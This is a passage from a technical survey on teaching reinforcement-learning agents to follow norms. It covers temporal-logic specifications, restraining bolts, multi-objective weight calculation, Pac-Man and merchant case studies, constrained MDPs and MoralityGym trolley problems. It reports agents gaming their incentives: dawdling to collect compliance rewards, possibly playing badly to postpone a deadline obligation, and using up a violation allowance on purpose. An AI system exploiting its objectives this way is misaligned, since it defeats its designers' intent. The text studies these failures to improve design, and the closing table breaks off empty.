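For a single obligation, the compliance specification is G(q → p), but a norm system may also contain definitions, exceptions and priorities. For example, if "do p when q" takes priority over "do not do p when r", the designer has to narrow the second rule to "do not do p when r and not q". Doing this by hand for a whole traffic code would be error-prone, so Neufeld and colleagues automated it.

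Their algorithm takes norms written in defeasible deontic logic, the logic used by the Pac-Man supervisor. For every possible combination of labels, a theorem prover derives the obligations that hold in a state with those labels. If it can derive an obligation but not its fulfilment, the algorithm records the combination as bad. The specification then forbids each bad combination with a formula of the form G ¬(…).

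The labels "inside" and "asleep" in the household rule have four possible combinations. Only the one with both labels is bad, so the result is G ¬(inside ∧ asleep), which is equivalent to the owner's formula.

The published formula lists only the labels that are true in a bad combination, so it can cancel exceptions. Suppose the robot may enter when the smoke alarm sounds. "Inside" and "asleep" without "alarm" is still a bad combination, so the algorithm again outputs G ¬(inside ∧ asleep), which keeps the robot out even when the alarm sounds. The designer can fix this by listing the false labels too, which gives G ¬(inside ∧ asleep ∧ ¬alarm).

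The number of combinations doubles with each added label. The merchant's states use 29 labels, for its goods, its surroundings and attacks on it, which makes about 537 million combinations. Most labels don't matter for any one set of norms, and the algorithm has to run only once, before training. This exponential growth would still rule out the algorithm for norms that refer to many features of the world.

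Norms about actions need an extra step, because labels describe only states. A second algorithm therefore represents each action by what is true before and after it. Picking up wood, for example, becomes "there is wood here, and in the next state someone has collected it". The algorithm tests every action with every combination of labels. If an action would fulfil an obligation in a state that otherwise counts as bad, the specification requires the action instead of forbidding the state. If an action would break a norm in an otherwise acceptable state, the specification forbids the action there.

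### The environmentally friendly merchant

The merchant crosses a forest to reach a market. It can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks, pick up what it has extracted, and unload its goods. It earns rewards for extracting, picking up and delivering goods. In some areas bandits attack, and the merchant can fight them, hand over its goods or try to escape. Trying to escape always fails in the version that Neufeld and colleagues used.

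The researchers did not run a shield in this case study because Tempest was still under development. Instead, for each specification, they chose by hand the most rewarding path it permits and compared it with the behaviour of a merchant under the normative supervisor. The study therefore tests the translations but provides no evidence about how an agent would learn with a shield built from them.

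The environmental norms are as follows:

- The merchant must be environmentally friendly.
- Deforestation counts as not environmentally friendly.
- Picking up wood counts as deforestation.
- As an exception, the merchant may pick up wood if it has none.

The algorithms reduce all this to one formula:

G((at_wood ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_wood ∧ X at_collected))

A merchant that already has wood and is standing next to more must not have collected it one step later. On the best permitted path, the merchant arrives at the market with one piece of wood, which is the same result the supervisor produces.

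But the merchant goes on felling trees whose wood it may not take, because it earns a small reward for extracting. This is a fault in the norms, which the formula translates correctly. Neufeld and colleagues then added that extracting wood from a tree also counts as deforestation, and that whenever the merchant may pick up wood, it may extract it as well. One permission now implies another, as in Governatori's example. The algorithm handled this without difficulty by adding a second formula:

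G((at_tree ∧ has_wood) → ¬(at_tree ∧ X at_wood))

The merchant now cuts down a single tree and takes its wood, again as it does under the supervisor.

This second formula is too broad. It describes extracting wood as "there is a tree here, and in the next state there is wood here", which is also true when the merchant walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is already lying on the ground. If the merchant is carrying wood, the formula forbids this harmless step. The map contained no such cell, so the fault didn't affect the results. A label that records the last action, like "knocked" in the household example, would distinguish cutting from walking but make the state larger.

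### The pacifist merchant

The other set of norms follows the pattern of the bandit rules in Neufeld's study of counting violations. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, and if it is in one, it must negotiate by unloading its goods. The duty to negotiate is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld and colleagues tried two ways of deciding which trajectories comply.

Under full compliance, a trajectory must not violate any norm. The algorithms then produce several formulas that together are equivalent to G ¬at_danger. The only way out of the merchant's home area leads through a dangerous area, so the merchant can never leave. If we remove the bridge from the six-state forest, a shield also prevents the merchant from leaving home. Home remains in the winning region because the merchant can stay there safely forever.

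Under weak compliance, a trajectory may violate a norm if it then fulfils the obligation that applies to that violation. The formula becomes

G(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty))

where "empty" means that the merchant has no goods. Whenever it is in danger, it must have something to hand over and must have handed it over one step later. Nothing in the formula discourages the merchant from entering dangerous areas, and the most rewarding path runs through both of them, although the merchant could have avoided one.

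Oddly, a merchant violates the formula as soon as it enters a dangerous area with no goods. It also violates the formula just after handing over all its goods, unless the label "at_danger" becomes false when the attack ends.

Neufeld and colleagues explain the failure with the "gentle murder" puzzle, published by the philosopher James Forrester in 1984, in which you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. Full compliance permits only trajectories without a murder. The duty to kill gently never applies in these, so deleting it changes nothing. Once a murder has happened, the formula is false whether the murder is gentle or cruel. Weak compliance also permits trajectories with gentle murders, so deleting the ban on killing changes nothing, and the remaining rule permits anyone to kill gently. Neufeld and colleagues prove both results for any such pair of norms, provided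 that other norms don't interfere.

The two obligations rank trajectories in three levels, with no murder at the top, gentle murder below it and cruel murder at the bottom. A formula can only divide trajectories into two groups, those that satisfy it and those that don't. Only the top level satisfies full compliance, and the top two levels satisfy weak compliance. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that a more expressive logic could state weak compliance more naturally, but a single formula in that logic would still divide trajectories into only two groups.

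Weak compliance is an accurate description for some norms. For example, if the law treats compensation as settling a breach of contract, a company that breaks the contract and pays has done all that the law requires. The merchant's norms are different because handing over goods to bandits doesn't make it acceptable to have sought the bandits out.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are a particular problem for safety properties, since nothing that happens after a violation can undo it. Similarly, a shield has no safe action to offer outside the winning region, so the designer has to supply a fallback, such as braking or choosing the least risky action. "Negotiate if you are in danger" is a rule for this situation, but a shield built from G ¬at_danger does not include it.

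A designer who knows the map could write a working formula that permits the merchant to enter the first dangerous area, requires it to negotiate there and forbids it from entering the other. But the designer would have to decide in advance which violations are unavoidable, and these change with every new map.

The supervisor produced the behaviour that Neufeld and colleagues wanted. The merchant passed through the dangerous area it could not avoid, gave up its goods there and stayed out of the other dangerous area. To get the same result from learning, they propose multi-objective reinforcement learning that aims for full compliance wherever possible and weak compliance where full compliance is unlikely. Strictly ranking compliance above everything else would not be enough, because a merchant that never leaves home complies fully. The agent would therefore stay there, as the lexicographic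 Pac-Man stayed on its starting square. Calling the ban on danger "too restrictive" assumes that reaching the market is worth one violation, and none of the pacifist norms includes that judgement.

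## Learning from punished violations with normative restraining bolts

No single formula could rank the pacifist merchant's violations, but an agent can learn that some violations are worse than others if each norm has its own formula and punishment. The agent also learns without the model of the forest that a shield would need, but the designer loses the shield's guarantee.

The technique goes back to *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019), which took the name from a device that restricts droids in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt is a separate program that gives a learning agent extra reward when its trajectory satisfies a temporal formula. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It receives reward for deliveries, but it can't tell the guests apart or keep track of who has received what. The bolt has its own sensors for these facts,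 and it rewards the robot for serving each guest exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. In a simulated party with two guests, the robot learned to do this in about a minute.

### From a formula to a punishment

The household rule "do not go in before you have knocked" can illustrate the construction, which has four steps:

1. Write a formula. Here it describes the violation: ¬knocked U (inside ∧ ¬knocked), meaning that the robot is at some point inside without having knocked. The formulas belong to a version of LTL for finite trajectories, in which "eventually" means "before the trajectory ends".
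2. Turn the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels one step at a time. Some of its states are accepting, and it is in one of these exactly when the trajectory so far satisfies the formula. This automaton starts in the state "no knock". A knock moves it to "knocked", where it stays. If the robot is inside before any knock, the automaton moves to "violated", its only accepting state, and stays there.
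3. Add the automaton's state to the agent's own state. "Hall" thus splits into "hall, no knock" and "hall, knocked".
4. Attach a payment to the accepting state, which can be negative. The agent receives it at every step that ends in that state, in addition to its ordinary reward, and learns as usual, for example by Q-learning.

Suppose that nobody is asleep and that knocking, entering and cleaning take one step each. Cleaning the bedroom earns 10 and ends the episode, γ is 0.9, and the punishment is 2. If the robot always acts as well as it can afterwards, its actions have these Q-values:

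| State of robot and automaton | Action | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom, knocked | clean | 10 |
| Bedroom, violated | clean | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Hall, knocked | enter | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Hall, no knock | enter | −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2 |
| Hall, no knock | knock | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

The robot therefore knocks and then enters. Without the automaton's state, a policy that chose to knock in the hall would keep knocking forever.

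De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the extended states is also optimal for the original problem, in which rewards depend on the whole trajectory. The agent needs to observe only the automaton's state, not the labels that determine it, so a designer can attach the same bolt to different agents. De Giacomo and colleagues tested this in the video game Breakout with a formula that required the player to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. One agent could only move its paddle, while the other could also shoot. Both learned to clear the columns in order, but the agent that could shoot needed five minutes of training and the other needed an hour.

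The extended state space can become very large. Five norms with three automaton states each multiply the number of states by up to 3⁵, or 243. The automata for typical norms are small, but a complicated formula can require an enormous one.

A bolt never blocks an action, and De Giacomo and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee compliance during or after training. The household robot has to enter without knocking at least once to discover the punishment, which is one reason to train it in a simulator. Even a fully trained robot will enter without knocking if the punishment is too small. With a punishment of 0.4 instead of 2, entering without knocking would be worth 8.24, more than the 8.1 for knocking first.

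### Paying for compliance makes agents dawdle

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapted the technique to norms. An agent rewarded for complying with a conditional norm also earns reward when the condition is false. For example, a robot rewarded for satisfying "if someone is asleep, stay out" would earn reward at every step while everyone was awake. In the experiments, agents rewarded this way prolonged their episodes to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles.

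They calculate the effect for a merchant that starts in a dangerous area. Extracting ore or wood earns 50, and each item earns another 100 at the market. A norm forbids cutting down the tree, and the merchant receives r for every step that complies with it. They compare three policies:

- The merchant extracts only ore and goes to the market.
- It also cuts down the tree and sells the wood.
- It stays in the dangerous area and makes 15 futile attempts to escape, after which it loses 50 and the episode ends.

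If the merchant cuts down the tree, it earns 50 at once and 100 six steps later, but misses out on one reward of r. With γ = 0.9, obeying is therefore better only if r is more than 50 + 0.9⁶ × 100, or about 103.14. Staying in the dangerous area earns five more of these rewards than going to the market, so going to the market is better only if r is less than about 59.99. No value of r satisfies both conditions.

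This calculation assumes that the payments resume after the merchant has cut down the tree. In the original construction they would stop, because a single violation makes an "always" formula false for the rest of the trajectory. The merchant would then lose six payments by cutting down the tree, and obeying would be better if r were more than about 22.0. A payment of 40 would therefore be enough to make the merchant obey, but it would do better to linger among the bandits for a few steps, then fight its way out and complete its journey without touching the tree. Lingering is better than leaving at once whenever r is more than about 21.6, so no payment makes the merchant both obey and hurry, and the conclusion still holds.

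A different discount factor might help in some environments, but the designer may already have chosen it to suit the agent's main task.

### Formulas for violations

Neufeld and colleagues therefore punish violations instead. They took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose non-fulfilment necessarily leads to a sanction. In a normative restraining bolt, each obligation has a violation specification, which is a formula that becomes true when the agent has violated the norm, and a punishment. The specification depends on the kind of obligation:

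| Kind | Example | General form | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | If someone is asleep, stay out of the room | when q, p | F(q ∧ ¬p) |
| Maintenance | Once the residents go to bed, keep the vacuum cleaner off until morning | once q, keep p true until d | F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) |
| Deadline | After leaving home, reach the market before sundown | once q, make p true before d | F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) |

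Each of these formulas becomes true at a definite step, so its negation is a safety property. An agent gains nothing by waiting while no norm applies, because it receives no reward for those steps.

Neufeld and colleagues change the automaton so that it resets after each violation. Without the reset, the robot in the knocking example would be punished at every step after barging in, even if it went back out and knocked. The punishment would also stop affecting later choices, because a merchant that had already entered one dangerous area would receive the same punishment whether or not it entered another. After a violation of an immediate or deadline obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force. The knocking rule is a maintenance obligation ("stay out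 until you have knocked"), so the robot receives a punishment of 2 for each step it spends inside and none after it leaves.

Exceptions are written as formulas that cancel a penalty. In one case study, one formula penalises the merchant 100 for cutting down a tree, and a second gives the 100 back if the merchant has no wood. The trained merchant cut down one tree and left the others alone. These formulas can mention actions directly, which the merchant's shield specification could not.

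The pacifist norms no longer require a choice between full and weak compliance. Neufeld and colleagues set a punishment of 5 for being in a dangerous area and another of 120 for failing to unload during an attack. The total punishment is therefore 0 for staying out of danger, 5 for negotiating, and 125 for fighting. The merchant gave up its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second, although the route through it offered more resources. In a third study, a punishment of 50 for missing the sundown deadline made the merchant take a shorter and less profitable route.

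In the pacifist study, the environment forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so the study does not show that the merchant would have left home by choice. The researchers also found the punishments by trial and error, so a designer would still have to guess the right penalty, as the household owner did.

### Calculating the smallest sufficient punishment

A method for calculating the right size already existed. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it with a simulated pedestrian whose way to work is blocked by rubbish. The pedestrian earns 20 on arrival and loses 1 at each step before that. A separate ethical reward is −1 for throwing the rubbish at someone and +1 for putting it in a bin. The agent maximises the ordinary reward plus w times the ethical reward.

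Only three policies are optimal for some positive w:

| Policy | Expected ordinary reward | Expected ethical reward | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside, whoever is there | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The third policy is better than the second if 0.59 + 0.24w is more than 1.43 + 0.12w. It earns 0.84 less ordinary reward and 0.12 more ethical reward, so w has to exceed 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. With w = 7.1, a Q-learning agent settled within 1,500 episodes on taking the rubbish to the bin.

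The general method first computes the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are optimal for some choice of weights. It then compares the two policies with the highest ethical reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that the method always produces a sufficient weight in a finite environment if some policy never breaks a norm and collects as much ethical reward for praiseworthy actions as possible.

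*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several values in lexicographic order and proves that any finite environment has weights for which every optimal policy is also best according to the ranking. These weights can be small. In an example with three ranked values and four actions, weights of 3, 1 and 4 select the right action, as do 10, 1 and 100. The method handled up to seven values and almost a million states in under five hours, although the computing time grows exponentially with the number of values.

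### One objective for each norm

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) applies these calculations to restraining bolts. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning. The agent learns separate Q-values for its task and for each norm. A norm's Q-value is the negative of the expected number of future violations, with later violations discounted. The agent multiplies each norm's Q-value by a weight, adds the results to the task's Q-value, and picks the action with the highest total.

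The designer now only ranks the norms, with the task always last. The target policy minimises discounted violations in that lexicographic order. The algorithm computes the relevant part of the convex hull and identifies the target policy. A linear program then finds the smallest weights that make this policy better than every other policy on the hull.

In the main case study, the merchant's first duty is to reach the market before sundown and its second is to avoid danger. Its only route to the market leads through a dangerous area. With only the danger norm, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. With both norms, it crossed that area, reached the market in time and avoided the other dangerous area, where it could have gathered more resources.

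The calculated weights were 15.5 for the sundown duty and 57.5 for the ban on danger, so the more important norm got the smaller weight. This is probably because the merchant already had an incentive to go to the market, where it could sell its goods, whereas avoiding the second dangerous area meant giving up resources. A weight reflects how much it takes to change the agent's behaviour, so reading the weights as moral priorities would put the norms in the wrong order.

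For the pacifist norms, the algorithm found that weights of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough, lower than the hand-picked weights of 5 and 120. Here too, the environment forced the merchant towards the market.

Separate Q-values also allow a designer to switch norms on and off. In another study, the merchant was at first forbidden to cut down trees, but after 15 steps it was allowed to do so whenever it had no wood. It passed the first tree, took wood from the second once the permission was in force, and then obeyed the ban again. But Q-values generally describe what happens under a particular policy, so if removing a norm changes the policy, the old values for the other norms may no longer be accurate.

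The main drawback is the time and memory needed to calculate the weights. For the two norms in the main study, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, on a map small enough for the agent to store every Q-value in a table.

### Two later violations or one now

Neufeld and colleagues define a maximally compliant policy as one that is optimal for every norm's objective at once. They prove that such a policy minimises the discounted count of violations of each norm, because each violation contributes −1 to that norm's objective.

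Such a policy exists if there are no dilemmas, meaning that every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms. The merchant faces a dilemma at home, because leaving is best for the sundown duty but staying is best for the ban on danger. The ranking is meant for such cases.

Even without dilemmas, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because later violations count less. Suppose the household robot must either wake one sleeper now or wake two sleepers ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the immediate violation counts as 1, while the two later ones count as 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the policy with the smaller discounted count wakes two people. At this discount factor, two violations count less than one immediate violation if they are at least seven steps away.

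People often discount future rewards because those rewards are uncertain or because earlier ones are more useful. Neither reason makes it less bad for a robot to wake someone ten steps from now if it is certain to do so. The discount factor here mainly suits the agent's task, but it also applies to the norms.

A higher discount factor reduces the problem. In episodes of at most 100 steps with at most five violations, a factor of 0.998 is high enough that a trajectory with fewer violations always has a lower discounted violation count. If episode length is unlimited, no factor below 1 guarantees this.

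Discounting also gives the agent a reason to postpone violations it can't avoid. Moving one from step 10 to step 11 reduces its count from about 0.35 to 0.31. Under a strict ranking, the agent would break any number of lower-ranked norms to delay a violation of the top norm this way, even if the delay benefits no one.

### A car that never leaves the garage

Strict rankings cause problems even without discounting. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk of a collision, so the best policy under a strict ranking is to stay parked in the garage, where there is no risk, and ignore the passenger.

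The method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues would still produce a weight. If a journey is worth 10 and the probability of a collision is one in a million, the weight must exceed 10 divided by 0.000001, or ten million. With that weight, the car stays in the garage, as the ranking requires. The calculation is correct, but the designer almost certainly didn't want that result.

Strict ranking can also keep the car from following lower-ranked norms. Suppose its second norm is to stop for pedestrians who want to cross, and each stop slightly raises the risk of being hit from behind. A car that ranks its norms strictly would never stop for them, however small the added risk. Neufeld and colleagues consider this a general problem in complex environments, because there is usually some risk of breaking an important norm.

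Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty for people. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others may become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. A ban only on collisions that are certain to happen would never affect the car's ordinary journeys, while a ban on any risk at all would stop it from driving. A ban that applies only above a threshold may permit each of a thousand journeys that together exceed the threshold, which is also how a shield can let the total risk exceed its limit. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues instead that such priorities can still provide satisfactory guidance under risk.

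A designer has to decide how much of a lesser good to give up for a small reduction in the risk of something worse. A strict ranking always requires giving up all of it, which few passengers or pedestrians would accept.

### Pac-Man with neural networks

The 2026 version replaces the strict ranking with a score for policies, and the table of Q-values with a neural network. Neufeld and colleagues tested two standard methods: a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a network to choose actions directly. The network receives 83 features of the game and the current state of each norm's automaton.

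Calculating the convex hull would be infeasible here, so the researchers search for punishments by trial. They train agents with different punishments, observe how they play and score each policy as follows:

score = (average game score / highest possible game score) + Σ b^rank × (share of possible violations avoided)

The sum runs over the norms, and more important norms have a higher rank. A large b approximates a strict ranking, while a smaller b lets a big improvement on a lesser norm make up for a slight deterioration on a more important one. The main experiments set b to 10 and ran 100 trials for each set of norms, with punishments between 50 and 5,000. Each trial trained five policies. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so the search took roughly 2,500 core-hours for each of the most demanding sets.

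The maze has 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, and the highest possible score is 1,795. The tests use the vegan and vegetarian norms from earlier Pac-Man studies and add a "hungry" norm, which requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. This norm conflicts with the vegan norm and takes priority over it. A "penalty" norm requires Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. The results below are averages over 20 trained policies, each tested on 10,000 games. In the first row no norm is in force, and the figures show how often the agent would have broken the hungry and vegan norms.

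| Norms | Method | Games in which Pac-Man broke the hungry norm | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963 |
| Hungry | PPO | 5.6% | – | 83.2% | 1,441 |
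| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

Under the vegan norm, the agents ate between five and nine ghosts per 1,000 games. The hungry agent with the normative supervisor had eaten 43, in a larger maze where ghosts were easier to avoid. Two other methods for deep networks, which plan with an abstract model of the game, had 60 and 190 violations per 1,000 games. The advantage of restraining bolts is less clear under the vegetarian norm. One of those two methods had 30 violations per 1,000 games, fewer than the DQN agent's 53 but more than the PPO agent's 24. The PPO agent also ate far fewer of the permitted blue ghosts, which partly explains its low figure. It probably had difficulty telling the two colours apart.

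The conflict between the hungry and vegan norms is the most demanding test. Ideally, Pac-Man eats exactly one ghost per game, which satisfies the hungry norm with the fewest violations of the vegan one. The PPO agent averaged 1.03 ghosts per game and ate more than one in 5.6% of games. With the penalty norm added, the agent almost always stopped for a turn after eating a ghost, so the bolt handled a contrary-to-duty obligation and a conflict at the same time.

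In this test, the DQN agent broke the hungry norm in 40.6% of games and ate a ghost in at most another 9%. In about half of all games it did neither, which is possible only if its score never reached 100. The deadline depends on Pac-Man's own score, so an agent can avoid the obligation by playing badly, much as a household robot can avoid its duty to raise the alarm by removing the battery. The average score of 44 doesn't show whether the agent learned to exploit this or failed to learn the game. Either way, the designer should choose a deadline that the agent can't postpone, such as sundown.

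Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game instead of the 83 features. These agents ate 0.9 ghosts per 1,000 games under the vegan norm. Under the vegetarian norm they ate about 100 forbidden ghosts per 1,000, because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. Training failed when the hungry and vegan norms conflicted. The punishment for missing the deadline arrives long after the missed opportunity, while the punishment for eating a ghost is immediate, so the agent struggles to learn that missing the deadline is worse.

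Even in these image experiments, the game gave the automata correct labels. A real robot would have to recognise the labelled facts itself, and any errors would lead to undeserved punishments or unpunished violations.

When the hungry norm had priority over the vegetarian one, raising b made the search select punishments that slightly reduced violations of the hungry norm but led Pac-Man to eat many more orange ghosts. With b = 10, the scoring formula subtracts 100 points from a policy for breaking the hungry norm. It subtracts 5 for eating an orange ghost, because a game has at most two of them and avoiding both is worth 10. One violation of the hungry norm therefore counts as much as eating 20 orange ghosts. With b = 2, it would count as much as eating four.

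## Limiting moral cost in grid-world trolley problems

The designer of a constrained MDP sets a limit on violations instead of choosing a punishment for each one, and the learning algorithm looks for the most rewarding policy within that limit. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two well-known algorithms of this kind on trolley problems. A simpler agent with a fixed moral penalty beat both in every reported scenario.

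### A limit on average cost

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a constrained MDP as an MDP with one or more cost functions Cᵢ, each with a limit dᵢ. The agent has to

maximise J(π) subject to J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i,

where J(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π and J_Cᵢ(π) is its expected discounted cost.

Both quantities are averages over all the trajectories the policy can produce. Suppose that pushing someone under a trolley has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and costs are not discounted. With a limit of 0.1, a policy that pushes someone in one episode out of ten satisfies the constraint, even though it pushes about 100 people over 1,000 episodes. Every trajectory that includes a push violates the safety property G ¬pushed.

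An agent that gains from violations will use up its allowance, so the limit permits deliberate violations as well as accidents. The household robot earns 9 by going straight into the bedroom and 6.56 by waiting for the sleeper to wake. If entering too early has a moral cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, the robot's best policy is to enter immediately 10% of the time and wait otherwise, for an average return of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6.56, or about 6.80.

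A limit of zero works like a safety property. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means that violations have probability zero. For limits above zero, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, propose giving each trajectory a budget. They point out that accumulated cost never falls, so a trajectory that exceeds its budget stays over it, which makes "never exceed the budget" a safety property. Their method adds the remaining budget to the state and penalises the agent at every step once the budget is gone. The penalty is infinite in theory, but in practice the designer has to choose a large number.

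### Two ways to stay within the limit

If the MDP is finite and the designer knows its transition probabilities, linear programming can find the best policy. In larger or unknown environments, researchers usually use one of two approaches.

Lagrangian methods put a price λ on cost. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price:

new λ = λ + η × (measured cost − limit), but never less than zero.

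Here η sets how fast λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of violation, which rises while the cost is above the limit and can fall once the policy is safe.

Suppose the household robot starts with a price of 0, η is 0.5, and the robot always adopts the best policy for the current price. Going straight in is worth 2.44 more than waiting, so the robot goes in until the price exceeds 2.44. Each round in which it goes in raises the price by 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45. After six rounds the price is 2.70 and the robot waits, which lowers the price by 0.05 per round. Six rounds later the price is 2.40 and the robot goes in again. From then on, it goes in once every ten rounds. Its average cost is then exactly 0.1, but it never follows a policy with that cost. If training stops on a round when the robot goes in, the owner gets a robot that goes in every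 time.

Real agents also take time to adapt when the penalty weight on cost changes. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, report that the resulting swings cause violations during training. They reduced these violations by adjusting the weight according to the current excess cost and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) addresses the same problem with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances.

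Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), developed by Achiam and colleagues, instead restricts each policy update. The algorithm collects trajectories with the current policy and uses them to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that keep the estimated cost within the limit and whose action probabilities diverge from the current policy's by at most δ on average.

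They prove that the true cost after such an update is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε measures how much the new policy's actions change the expected cost in the state where they change it most. The MoralityGym experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which makes the second term 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.001, the policy may exceed the limit by 1.4, or more than one whole violation per episode. With these settings, the bound offers almost no protection. It also assumes that some nearby policy has an estimated cost within the limit. If none does, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost.

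### Trolley problems with ranked norms

MoralityGym contains 98 small environments, made by placing different numbers of humans, animals and robots in 11 layouts. The agent is a robot that gets a reward of 100 for reaching a goal, a penalty of 100 if a trolley hits it, and a small penalty for every step. It can walk, wait or interact with what is next to it, by flipping a lever or pushing a character one square away.

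In the PushOrSwitch layout, a trolley is heading for five people. The robot can flip a lever to turn the trolley onto a track with three people, or push a bystander in front of the trolley, which kills only the bystander.

Rosen and colleagues define a norm by four components:

- a signature φ, which names a morally relevant pattern, such as "a push causes harm"
- an adherence function ρ(π), which measures from 0 to 1 how far policy π shows that pattern on average
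- a force f, which gives the norm's priority and must differ from the force of every other norm
- a modality, which is either "prescribed" or "prohibited"

A policy's score M on a norm is ρ if the norm prescribes the pattern and 1 − ρ if the norm prohibits it, so the best score is always 1. For the norm "minimise harm" in PushOrSwitch, ρ is the expected number of deaths divided by five.

A morality chain ranks norms by force. To combine the scores into one number, they give the lowest norm a weight of 1 and calculate the others from the bottom up:

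weight of a norm = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference in a score that the designer considers significant. With two norms and β = 0.01, the higher norm's weight is (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200. The overall score, called the morality metric, is the weighted average (200M₁ + M₂) / 201. For the three choices in PushOrSwitch, this gives:

| Choice | Deaths | Metric if "do not push" ranks first | Metric if "minimise harm" ranks first |
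|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Each ranking puts the right choice on top, but when "do not push" ranks first, saving two lives by flipping the lever raises the metric by only 0.002.

The weights strictly enforce the ranking only for differences of at least β. A robot that pushes someone in 0.4% of episodes but otherwise prevents every death scores 200.2 / 201, slightly more than one that never pushes anyone and lets everybody die. This tolerance may be an advantage because it avoids the problem of the car that never left its garage.

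For training, MoralityGym also calculates a moral cost at each step t:

cₜ = Σ wₙ × [norm n first violated at t] + Σ wₙ × (uₙ(t) − min) / (max − min)

The first sum covers norms about events, such as "do not push". Its bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The second sum covers norms about amounts of harm uₙ, with each amount scaled by its possible range. If three of five people die, the norm about human deaths contributes 0.6 times its weight.

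Events count only once per episode, whereas restraining bolts reset after each violation. If a robot pushes a second person in the same episode, the second push doesn't count under the norm about pushing, although the extra death still counts under the norm about deaths.

### Five learners and four rankings

The tests use four morality chains, which Rosen and colleagues base on moral philosophy and on psychological research into how people judge harm:

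| Chain | Norms, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Utility | minimise harm to humans, to animals, to robots |
| Utility with agent harm | minimise harm to humans, to animals; avoid harm to the agent itself; minimise harm to robots |
| Dual-process | do not personally harm a human; minimise harm to humans; then the same pair of norms for animals, and for robots |
| Dual-process with agent harm | as above, with harm to the agent itself just above "minimise harm to robots" |

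"Dual-process" refers to a theory that moral judgement combines a quick emotional aversion to direct harm with slower reasoning about consequences. The psychological evidence supports the order of the norms more than it supports treating that order as strict. People may find pushing someone worse than flipping a lever without believing that a push could never be justified, however many lives it saved.

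Rosen and colleagues compared five learners:

- a random policy
- PPO trained only on the task reward
- "shaped" PPO, which receives the task reward minus 50 times the moral cost
- PPO-Lagrangian, with a limit of zero on moral cost
- CPO, also with a limit of zero

Most training runs lasted a million steps, and the results are averages over three random seeds and all variants of a layout. Each variant's metric includes only the norms relevant to that variant. The table shows 8 of the 14 reported combinations of chain and layout.

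| Chain | Layout | Random | PPO | Shaped PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
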